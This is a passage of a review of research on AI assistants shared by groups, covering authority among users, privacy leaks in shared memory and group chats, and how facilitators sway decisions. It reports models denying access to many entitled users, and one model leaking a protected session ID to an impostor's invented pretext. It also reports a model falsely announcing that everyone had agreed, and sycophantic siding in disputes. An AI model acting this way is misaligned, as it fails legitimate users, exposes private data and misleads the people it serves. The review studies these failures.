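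In a family, a person's interests can matter even when they have little authority. Parents can reasonably control spending and set limits for a young child, so their instructions take precedence on those matters, but the child's enjoyment of the holiday still counts and might even deserve extra weight. Neither parent automatically outranks the other, even if only one of them holds the subscription. An older child may have the final say on some matters, such as which friends to invite.

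In a workplace, the employer is a recognised authority and can set a policy on whose instructions take priority. That priority should vary with the task. A finance manager may have final authority over a budget but no authority over a medical question that a junior nurse is responsible for. Yang and colleagues recommend deriving authority from ownership, delegation and consent, under a policy that people can inspect. They also want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions, and warn that ranking people by seniority alone could entrench existing power inequalities.

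### Can models follow a rule they are given?

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and tested 26 models on it. They fixed the benchmark's weights and limits in advance, so the tests measure whether a model can apply a stated rule but not whether it can find a fair one. All the users' messages carried the same standard "user" label, so the researchers added names to tell people apart.

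The instruction task has two parts, each with two to ten users. In 304 scenarios, the model decides which requests to accept. For example, a chief executive may want to halt a project that an engineer wants to continue. The user with higher authority always wins a conflict, regardless of how many lower-ranked users disagree. The selection score, F1, is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number the model accepted plus the number it should have accepted. It falls if the model accepts a request it should have rejected, or the reverse. In another 1,298 scenarios, the model must carry out the requests, and simple checks test whether it met conditions such as a word limit.

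The other tasks run over several turns, and another model plays the users. In 216 access scenarios, the assistant guards a restricted resource and has a list of the people who may see it. Some users who aren't on the list falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or use role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing restricted, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for. In 216 scheduling scenarios, the assistant has to find a meeting time that suits every required attendee. In half of these, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

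| Model | Selecting requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Service | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
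| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The best models are good at deciding whose request takes precedence when the prompt spells out the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship in July 2026, scores 96.9 on this. It also protects the restricted resource almost perfectly, but denies access to about 40% of the people entitled to see it. An assistant can therefore score high on privacy and still ignore legitimate instructions.

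#### When users disagree

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to conflict, but their control experiment supports this only for some models. They gave four models the highest-authority requests from the conflict scenarios with everyone else's messages removed. This raised accuracy by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o mini, made no clear difference for GPT-5.2, and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two models also did worse on single requests from the conflict scenarios than on single requests from the other scenarios, so much of their drop probably comes from harder requests rather than the disagreement.

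The researchers also tested whether models follow the stated ranking or defer to senior job titles. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority.

#### With more turns and more people

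Assistants tend to follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, but after the user invented a pretext, it revealed a protected session ID while still saying that access was forbidden. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will keep to a rule.

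In the access task, all four models the researchers tested served authorised users better when the other speakers were removed, and GPT-5.2 improved by 39 points. Refusing an impostor seems to make a model more likely to refuse other users too. But three of the four models leaked more when alone with the attacker, perhaps because legitimate users' requests had reinforced the policy.

As groups grew from two to twenty people, scheduling succeeded less often and took more turns. To find out why, the researchers kept the calendars the same but let one organiser speak for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the constraints were available at the start. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of separate people, not in finding a free slot. For example, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30 on Wednesday,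 although a participant called Rupert had said that time was impossible.

The benchmark uses artificial workplaces with simulated staff. Human raters found most of a sample of 60 access and scheduling cases plausible, but scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute scores. The benchmark includes no groups of friends and no weights that change with the task, which Yang and colleagues leave for future work.

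### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Yang and colleagues tried to keep models from losing track of rules by stating them more clearly in the prompt. They added a register of identities and authority levels and a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and had no clear effect on the other two models.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move much of the work into ordinary software around the model. Their system has four parts:

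1. The Gatekeeper, a conventional program, looks up each person's authority and permissions before the model writes anything.
2. The Mediator, which does use a language model, plans how to treat each request. It can't change who is authorised or whose authority is higher, but it can accept a junior person's request where it is compatible with a senior person's.
3. A separate Worker writes the reply to each user. It sees that user's messages and the Mediator's guidance, but not the other users' conversations, so one user can't slip instructions into another's reply.
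4. The Compliance Checker, also a conventional program, inspects each reply. If a reply to an unauthorised person contains a protected string of text, the program replaces it with a refusal. In the instruction task, it reports any failed condition so that the model can revise its answer.

Fan and colleagues ran the access and instruction tasks from Muses-Bench on four models, with and without this system. They did not test scheduling. Each cell below gives the percentage without the system, then with it.

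| Model | Privacy | Service to authorised users | Carrying out instructions under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The privacy scores are perfect partly because the filter blocks the same strings that the score counts as leaks. A reply that paraphrased a secret could pass both the filter and the test. Before the filter ran, DeepSeek and Gemini scored 93.2% and 93.9% on privacy, almost the same as without Harness-MU. Nearly all the improvement in those models therefore came from the filter rather than from separating the users.

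The gain in service is more impressive because the filter can't produce it. Each Worker is told whether the person is authorised, so it doesn't have to work that out from a conversation full of impostors. The system has another advantage in the instruction task, where the checker runs the same tests that determine the score. But this accounts for only 3.0 to 6.5 points of the improvement under conflict. For GPT-4.1 nano, accuracy had already risen from 30.9% to 71.6% before any revision.

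A user can persuade a model that an emergency justifies an exception to a rule. Such arguments have no effect when a program outside the model enforces the rule by checking a list. The developer can also inspect the list, log each decision and keep the same rules when changing models. This approach takes more computation because every user needs a separate Worker. In the DeepSeek access tests, the system processed far more text than the ordinary assistant but took 11% less time, with the Workers running in parallel.

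This approach suits a workplace where someone has already written down who may do what. It helps the three friends much less. A program could rule out restaurant A if it had information about Ben's allergy and the kitchen, but it can't determine whether a total of 19 is better than a total of 18 that leaves nobody unhappy. Harness-MU also gains much of its reliability by writing each user a separate reply, but the friends need a single decision because they can book only one table.

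## What private information can leak in a shared chat?

When an assistant replies to a group, everyone in it can read the whole reply. Suppose Leila tells her assistant that she is ten weeks pregnant and asks which foods to avoid. A week later, her parents and brother start a group chat to plan a summer holiday, and she adds the same assistant. Her mother asks why the assistant left the diving resort out of its suggestions. The answer that Leila is pregnant would be true and relevant, but it would reveal news that Leila should be the one to announce.

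Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The same fact can therefore be fine to share in one conversation and a violation in another. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), these norms specify the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared).

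| | Leila asks about food | The assistant answers her mother |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Leila | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | Her parents and brother |
| Subject | Leila | Leila |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get advice | Leila decides who hears and when, and she hasn't agreed |

The theory allows the assistant to take the pregnancy into account without mentioning it. It could favour resorts with plenty to do on land and leave out the reason. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from work, in which a colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Leila's mother may still guess, though, if the assistant also drops the wine tour and asks how far the hotel is from a hospital.

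People don't always agree on the norms for sharing information, and families rarely write them down. When Gupta and colleagues had IT specialists check their labels for workplace facts, the specialists agreed 86.5% of the time on whether a fact belonged in a task and 80.6% on who could see it.

### Personal memory carried into a group

Chen and colleagues' review reports that models leak more in groups than in comparable one-to-one conversations. The evidence comes from *MuPPET* (2026), by Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues. They generated 562 artificial workplace chats in teams of 20. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes from that person's earlier private conversations with colleagues. In one case, the notes include Daniel's health condition, which makes weekend shifts difficult for him. A colleague then asks the assistant in front of the team who can take the weekend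 shift. The assistant can say Daniel is unavailable, but mentioning his health counts as a leak. Another model judged the replies and also counted strong hints as leaks.

For the comparison, the researchers gave each model the same material twice. In the one-to-one version, they told it that only the colleague who asked the question would see the reply. Both versions included a note saying who should not learn the sensitive information.

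| Model | Leaks, one-to-one | Leaks, group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6% | 70.4% |

Six of the seven models leaked more in the group. Llama 3.1 leaked slightly less, but most of the percentages seem to be based on about 160 conversations each, so that difference could easily be chance, as could the gaps of six or seven points for two of the Qwen models. The rates for Gemini and GPT-5.5 roughly doubled, which is less likely to be chance.

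Few real users would write the assistant a note saying what to keep private from whom. When the researchers ran the benchmark without such a note, GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49.0% of conversations and Gemini in 39.1%.

To find out why the models leaked secrets, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions about 200 of the conversations: who was present, who already knew the secret, and whether it would be appropriate to tell a particular person or the whole group. The Llama models often lost track of who was there. The two strongest models mostly either misjudged what was suitable for the group or answered every question correctly and leaked anyway. Teaching a model what is appropriate to share therefore won't necessarily stop it from leaking.

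Newer models still have trouble separating useful facts from private ones. Gupta and colleagues tested 265 workplace scenarios in which a single assistant had access to a whole team's information and strict instructions to protect privacy. Claude Fable 5.1 picked out 40.3% of the facts it should have left alone, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.8% and GPT-6 Astra 19.3%. These rates cover the facts an assistant gathers before it makes a decision, which may not all appear in its answer, and they count a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. They therefore aren't comparable with Ruzzetti and colleagues' figures.

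The type of fact made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. Leila's pregnancy is at risk of being picked out because it is relevant to the holiday.

### One person's words in another person's session

A shared assistant can leak private information between people who talk to it at different times. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) describes a shared voice assistant that hears a secret from one person, apparently in private, and reveals it when someone else asks a question hours later.

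*GateMem* (2026) tested assistants whose memory many people could add to and query. It used 91 long episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 test questions. Some questions came from people entitled to an answer, some came from people who weren't, and others were attempts to recover something a user had asked the assistant to delete. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 with the whole history in its context, the setup that usually worked best.

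| Setting | Correct answers to entitled people | Access failures | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Office | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Education | 85.6% | 12.8% | 7.8% |
| Household | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Weaker models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 69.0% of the access questions and 64.9% of the deletion questions in the office setting. These failures include some responses that leaked nothing. For example, an assistant failed a deletion question if it refused to discuss the fact instead of saying it had no such memory.

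Indirect questions caused many of the failures. For example, a user might ask whether a deleted instruction said to call a certain person after six, and the assistant would confirm that it did. Deletion is also difficult because software turns conversations into summaries and other records. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), when someone leaves a group or retracts a statement, the deletion has to reach every copy derived from the deleted material, and research on shared memory rarely tests this.

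### Shared accounts and shared storage

People who share an account can read one another's history. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared subscriptions to AI services and interviewed 36 sharers. Three interviewees didn't know exactly how many others used the account. The researchers argue that a chat history reveals more than a list of watched films because it shows how someone reasons, what they don't understand and how they feel. Sharers often rely on an unspoken rule against reading other people's chats, but they can't check whether a chat breaks the group's rules without opening it. The survey recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so it can't show how common sharing is.

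In families, the person reading the chat history may have authority over the person who wrote it. Chen and colleagues describe parents who inspected their children's prompts or required permission before use. Such oversight can protect a child, but it also removes a private place to ask an embarrassing question.

Private information can leak even between separate accounts if the software behind them stores everyone's data together. This can happen in the cloud application with a common cache described earlier, or when two departments search the same company documents through one assistant. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that AI agents share. Direct requests made with a customer-wide key returned all 164 records that the requesting agent should not have been able to access. Semantic search, which finds text with a similar meaning, returned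 forbidden records in 43.9% of tests. No records leaked between separate fleets of agents in 80 tests.

Shared memory is popular because it helps agents find information. When Gupta and colleagues gave each person's agent a private memory and access to a shared one, the agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. They also sent each other fewer inappropriate messages, mainly because they could read the shared memory instead of asking. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person's messages or memory rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

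### People who never used the assistant

Leila's brother might connect his email and calendar to his own assistant. If they contain a forwarded clinic appointment and a cancelled ski trip, the assistant could infer that Leila is pregnant, even though she never told it anything. Chen and colleagues found research showing that agents can combine such scattered details to draw sensitive conclusions about a user's friends and relatives.

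In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), researchers had a language model draw inferences from people's phone data, including some about diagnoses and medication. Of these inferences, 70.3% concerned the phone's user, and another 23.9% concerned either the user or someone close to them. Some were wrong, but wrong inferences can still do harm. A relative who has no account has no page where she can see, correct or delete what the assistant has concluded about her.

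### What the remedies cost

#### Keeping group and private memory apart

ChatGPT's group chats used this remedy, which would have protected Leila as long as she didn't mention the pregnancy in the group. But the assistant then knows much less. *HEAMS* (2026) tested assistants on 729 tasks that called for some personal facts and not others. Without memory, an assistant disclosed 1.2% of the facts it should have withheld, but it was helpful on only 33.9% of tasks. With the full history in context, it disclosed 50.8% of those facts and was helpful on 94.7% of tasks.

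A less drastic option is to recall a fact only when the task needs it. Adding this rule to one memory system cut disclosures from 35.3% to 16.7%, while helpfulness fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. The assistant still leaked something in about 30% of the family tasks.

Strict separation also blocks information that people are entitled to reuse. If Ben mentions his shellfish allergy in the friends' group chat, the assistant won't be able to use it when he later asks for a restaurant recommendation in a private chat.

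#### Labelling each fact with its audience

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that avoids this loss. The software labels every stored fact with *A*, the set of people present when the assistant recorded it. Before each reply, it works out *V*, the set of people who can see the current conversation. A fact enters the model's context only if

*V* ⊆ *A*

The assistant can use a private fact only if everyone now present was also present when the fact was shared. Ben's allergy came up when Ana, Ben and Chloe were present, so the assistant can use it when Ben is alone. Leila mentioned her pregnancy when no one else was present, so the assistant can't use it in the family chat. If the software can't tell who is present, the assistant can use only public facts.

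In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Liu tested the rule on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. Under the rule, no forbidden fact entered any of 200,000 contexts, while ordinary search by relevance put forbidden facts into 82% of its contexts. The rule prevents such leaks by design, so the more informative result is that the labelled memory still found 97.2% of the facts people were entitled to, compared with 74.0% when each conversation had its own memory and 67.4% for ordinary search. Ordinary search did worst because other people's facts took up places in its short list of results.

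The rule also prevents the assistant from using a fact without revealing it, which Leila might want. The assistant can't steer the family away from the diving resort if it never sees the reason. The rule can also withhold facts that everyone in the chat already knows. If Leila tells her mother in one chat and her brother in another, neither record covers a chat with both of them. Liu accepts this overblocking because software that inferred who already knew a fact could be wrong. The later design lets an authorised person explicitly widen a fact's audience, but that person has to remember to do it.

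Labels are reliable only if the assistant correctly identifies who is speaking. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) cites recent tests in which memory systems built for one user confused the people in a group. Account names prevent much of this confusion in typed chat, but a smart speaker in a kitchen has to tell people apart by voice.

#### Checking a reply before sending it

A check at the end lets the assistant use a fact without stating it. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested a strict privacy instruction and, separately, a prompt that guided the model through explicit steps of privacy reasoning. Each cell below gives the share of replies that leaked, then the share that used the person's legitimate preferences.

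| Model | No protection | Strict instruction | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0% / 82.0% | 9.3% / 65.8% | 12.9% / 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% / 74.9% | 9.2% / 65.8% | 17.9% / 73.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5% / 81.1% | 51.4% / 77.4% | 31.1% / 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% / 69.9% | 54.1% / 66.6% | 27.6% / 53.4% |

For Gemini, the step-by-step check halved the leaks with almost no loss of usefulness. Gupta and colleagues instead filtered what GPT-5.6 Sol had gathered. The better of two filters cut inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts that remained also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%.

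Liu objects that such checks come too late because the model has already read the secret, but Leila would probably care more about whether her family reads it. The stronger objection is that a checker has to judge every reply correctly, including those that only hint at the secret, while an audience label works the same way every time.

#### Processing on the device

A model that runs on someone's own phone or computer can keep a conversation off the company's servers, but the other people in the chat still see its replies. Models small enough to run locally also tend to leak more to them. Without protection, the five smaller models in Ruzzetti and colleagues' test leaked in 58% to 69% of conversations. Training a model for privacy doesn't necessarily help. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a small model trained this way picked out 76.2% of the inappropriate facts, three times the rate of GPT-5.6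 Sol.

A small local model may be useful as a filter for a large remote one. GroupGPT removes personal details from messages before they reach GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues describe a headset system that crops camera images on nearby hardware and asks the user to confirm before it uploads them. The remote model may give a worse answer if it needs information that the filter removed.

### When one member invites the assistant

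If Ben adds an assistant to a thread with Ana and Chloe, he can agree to let a company process his own messages but not Ana's. She may have written about losing her job when only her friends could read the thread. In contextual integrity terms, Ben has added a recipient that Ana didn't choose.

Someone in a shared chat may see the assistant's name and still not think of the company that runs it as a recipient. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, disabled people had detailed expectations of what an assistant should do with their information, but said less about the company behind it. An invitation should therefore state who receives the messages, how long each recipient keeps them and whether the assistant can read messages sent before it joined.

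People who receive a link to a new group chat can decline to join. But ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages can read a thread whose other members have never opened ChatGPT, so they may not get a chance to refuse. Chen and colleagues note a similar weakness in guidance for wearable AI devices, which may rely on the wearer to warn people nearby. Even with a warning, someone who objects may have to leave the conversation, which is hard to do in a family or a work team.

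Chen and colleagues collected proposals for visible signs that an assistant is recording, real-time consent and a way for individuals to opt out. Opting out is hard to make work in a group conversation. If the assistant ignores Ana's messages, it may book the weekend she has just ruled out, and it can still learn what she wrote when Ben quotes her. It also has to keep identifying her in order to ignore her. If she agrees at first and later changes her mind, the company has to find her words in every summary and memory the assistant has made from the group's conversation.

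## Can an assistant sway a group's decisions?

An assistant can change a group's decision without recommending an option. Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing between a cottage by the sea and a hotel in town for their weekend. Ana wants the cottage, the other two lean towards the hotel, and they ask the assistant to sum up. If it mentions that the cottage is £40 cheaper but not that it is an hour further away, it frames the choice around price. If it gives Ana's long messages a paragraph and the others' short ones a line, the two-to-one split looks even. Timing can matter too. A budget it suggests before anyone has named a figure may become the starting point for the discussion, and a summary just before the vote is the last thing everyone reads.

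The assistant can also openly take one person's side. The friends know that Ana loves the sea and can allow for that when she argues for the cottage. They have no such reason to discount an assistant they think is neutral, so they may not notice a slight bias in its summary.

### What impartiality would require

OpenAI suggested using its group chats to settle friendly debates with "an impartial referee", but its announcement includes no standard for impartiality. A football referee applies rules that both teams accepted before the match. In a debate over a fact, such as which of two films came out first, the rule is that the right answer wins, whoever gave it. There is no agreed rule for choosing between the cottage and the hotel, and, as with the two restaurants, picking a rule can decide the result.

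Two checks can help show whether an assistant is swaying a group. First, its verdict should stay the same if the members' names, the order of their messages or the person who asks are swapped. Second, groups that use the assistant should reach the same decisions, on average, as similar groups without it, unless it has given them new information or better reasons. An assistant that always repeated the most extreme proposal, no matter who made it, would pass the first check but fail the second, because it would still shift the group's decisions.

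### Facilitators in live discussions

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators, which manage a discussion, in three-person text chats. Each group did three tasks in random order. In one, members discussed a contested policy without having to agree. In another, they had to form a team and divide real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power and ruled out an even split. In the other, they had to agree unanimously on a charity, which then received a donation.

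In the first study, 144 groups worked with a Gemini model that followed prompts the researchers had written for each of three tasks. The researchers then used models to analyze most of these conversations and the participants' feedback, and to produce one set of 53 rules for all three tasks. In the second study, 154 new groups worked with the same Gemini model following those rules.

| | Researchers' prompts | Learned rules |
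|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Groups that agreed a valid split of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 203 | 144 |

The learned rules required the facilitator to stay silent during rapid exchanges, to ask one person one question at a time, and to avoid proposing numbers that could anchor the group. People reported less friction. Liu, Kuo and colleagues conclude that task outcomes did not get worse, since the drops in agreement could be due to chance, but the study was too small to establish this. For the split of the money, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in agreement of about 17 percentage points to a rise of about one.

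GUIDE can't show whether an AI facilitator changes what a group decides, because every group had one. The researchers also ran the two studies separately instead of assigning groups to them at random, and people in the second began with lower expectations of AI. In both studies, participants' views moved slightly towards the policy under discussion, by 0.15 on a five-point scale, but they might have moved as far without a facilitator.

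In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three participants helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as hasty agreement and mostly asked questions.

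Neither facilitator clearly increased agreement, which was already high. But the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. Even so, the result (p < 0.001) remains statistically significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals from members, which made those proposals more prominent and perhaps more respectable. Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favour or oppose a charity.

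Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet members' shares of the messages were about as unequal as before, and the three people together sent an average of 14 messages instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, since a quiet member may be better heard when a summary includes their point, even if they don't write more. Still, the message counts show that the facilitators failed to draw quiet people into the conversation. Some facilitators also wrote a lot. In the smaller study, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote 100.

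### When facilitation helps

Earlier research often kept the AI out of the conversation. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It drafts and revises statements on social and political issues to find wording that a group can endorse. Researchers have since moved on to assistants that join the conversation.

The case for these live facilitators is strongest when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, in which everyone receives some common facts and some private ones, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. But groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

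In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. In some groups, a GPT-4o facilitator posted every 90 seconds, often inviting a particular person to contribute. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups.

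The extra facts didn't improve the decisions. Groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting the pros and cons that members had mentioned would have led 63% of the AI-facilitated groups to the best city, so at least 40% of these groups had enough information and still chose badly. One possible reason is that groups gave more weight to facts about the city that had looked best to each member at the start. Human facilitators, who were participants without special training, made no clear difference either.

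*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success in a study of 138 groups of three, each choosing a job candidate. The facilitator could summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. After every new message, a model scored how useful each of these actions would be, and the facilitator spoke only if a score passed a threshold. The facilitator had no information about the candidates' ratings or which one was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 unaided groups (32.6%) and in 52 of 92 groups with a facilitator (56.5%).

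The improvement is large, but it may partly reflect greater unanimity. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as a failure if only two of its three members picked the right candidate. The task was also easier in one respect, because members started with information that favoured different candidates, whereas everyone in Alsobay and colleagues' groups started with the same wrong favourite. The better results may come from the task as well as from the facilitator's timing or counterarguments.

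Córdova and colleagues also compared a facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that messaged each member privately. Groups made the right choice equally often with either, but people preferred the public one. Some disliked that the private facilitator gave each member a different message. A public message also lets other members object to a misleading summary.

The same intervention can help one group and mislead another. Arguing for a neglected option improves the decision if members have overlooked something, but may only delay them if their first choice was right. In a hiring task, researchers can count correct answers to see whether the intervention helped, but there is no correct answer when three friends choose between a cottage and a hotel. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help in such cases.

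### When several AI voices agree

A group chat may contain more than one assistant, and people find it hard to be the only one who disagrees with a group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), they went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when they had one ally.

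In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) looked for a similar effect with AI advisers. Participants made a prediction, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, then saw the advisers' predictions and could change their own. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The table covers cases where a participant's first prediction differed from that of the majority of three advisers.

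| Prediction | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: split panel | Unanimous panel | Switched from a wrong answer to a right majority: split panel | Unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% | 46% | 90% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% | 31% | 54% |
| Wanting a second date | 65% | 32% | 37% | 59% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer but less likely to accept a correction. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. Overall, people did better with three advisers than with one on the income and dating tasks, but five brought no further benefit.

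It makes sense to follow a unanimous panel if its members judge independently. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. So when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343/0.370). But if the three are copies of one model that always give the same answer, their agreement adds nothing, and they are right only 70% of the time. Three people in a group chat might each bring an assistant with a different name without realising that all three run on the same model.

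In conversation, too, several agents exert more pressure than one. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents. People's opinions shifted more with several agents than with one. Five agents had no more effect than three, and drove more people away from the agents' position. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest when all three agents disagreed with them. When only one did, their opinions changed less and more slowly. Effects on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. In both experiments, each person talked with the agents without other people present who might have offered support.

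In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play a game together. Over 40 rounds, players met in random pairs, described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions. The final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group when agents made up an eighth of the players, but 23% less alike when agents made up a third. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was high again, but players described the shape the way the agents did, by listing triangles and squares. The human-led group had settled on images such as a sitting rabbit.

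The condition with the fewest agents had only three, which implies a single group of 24 players, so some of the differences may be specific to the groups tested. The model also mattered. When a weaker model supplied a third of the players, agreement returned to roughly the level of the all-human group.

### Two people in a dispute

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the person it is talking to, takes a different form when two people in a chat disagree. Suppose Ana cancels their weekend trip and Ben wants her to pay the whole cancellation fee. If Ana asks the assistant who is right and it sides with her just to please her, the answer is unfair to Ben, who can also read it. It could split the blame to please them both, but that would be unfair if one of them was plainly in the wrong.

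In private chats, the assistant can tell Ana that she owes nothing and Ben that she owes everything. Neither notices the contradiction, and each returns to the argument more certain. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term moral sycophancy for a model clearing both sides of a conflict when each tells their own version. Part of the problem is that the assistant has heard only one account. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, describes models that assume a client's version of events is true and then use real legal knowledge to support it.

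A group chat could correct a one-sided account, since Ben can add what Ana left out. It is largely unknown whether assistants then judge fairly, because tests with both disputants in one thread appear to be very scarce. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It uses 60 disputes over matters such as shared property, loans and child custody, with an account from each side based on the same facts. It swaps which party the prompt calls "me" and which account comes first, then measures how much the model's support shifts. A referee should pass this test, but the model in it still answers to a single user.

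In a test for group chats, both people would need to write under their own names and react to the assistant's verdict. The test would also need to vary who asks, who writes more and who complains more forcefully. ChatGPT's group chats tied each reply to one member, so it would have been worth checking whether the assistant favoured whoever had asked.

### One shared assistant or one each

Each friend could use their own assistant to try to avoid a biased referee. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated this choice in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something limited. In these scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a booking. In each scenario, either one agent served everyone, or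 each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

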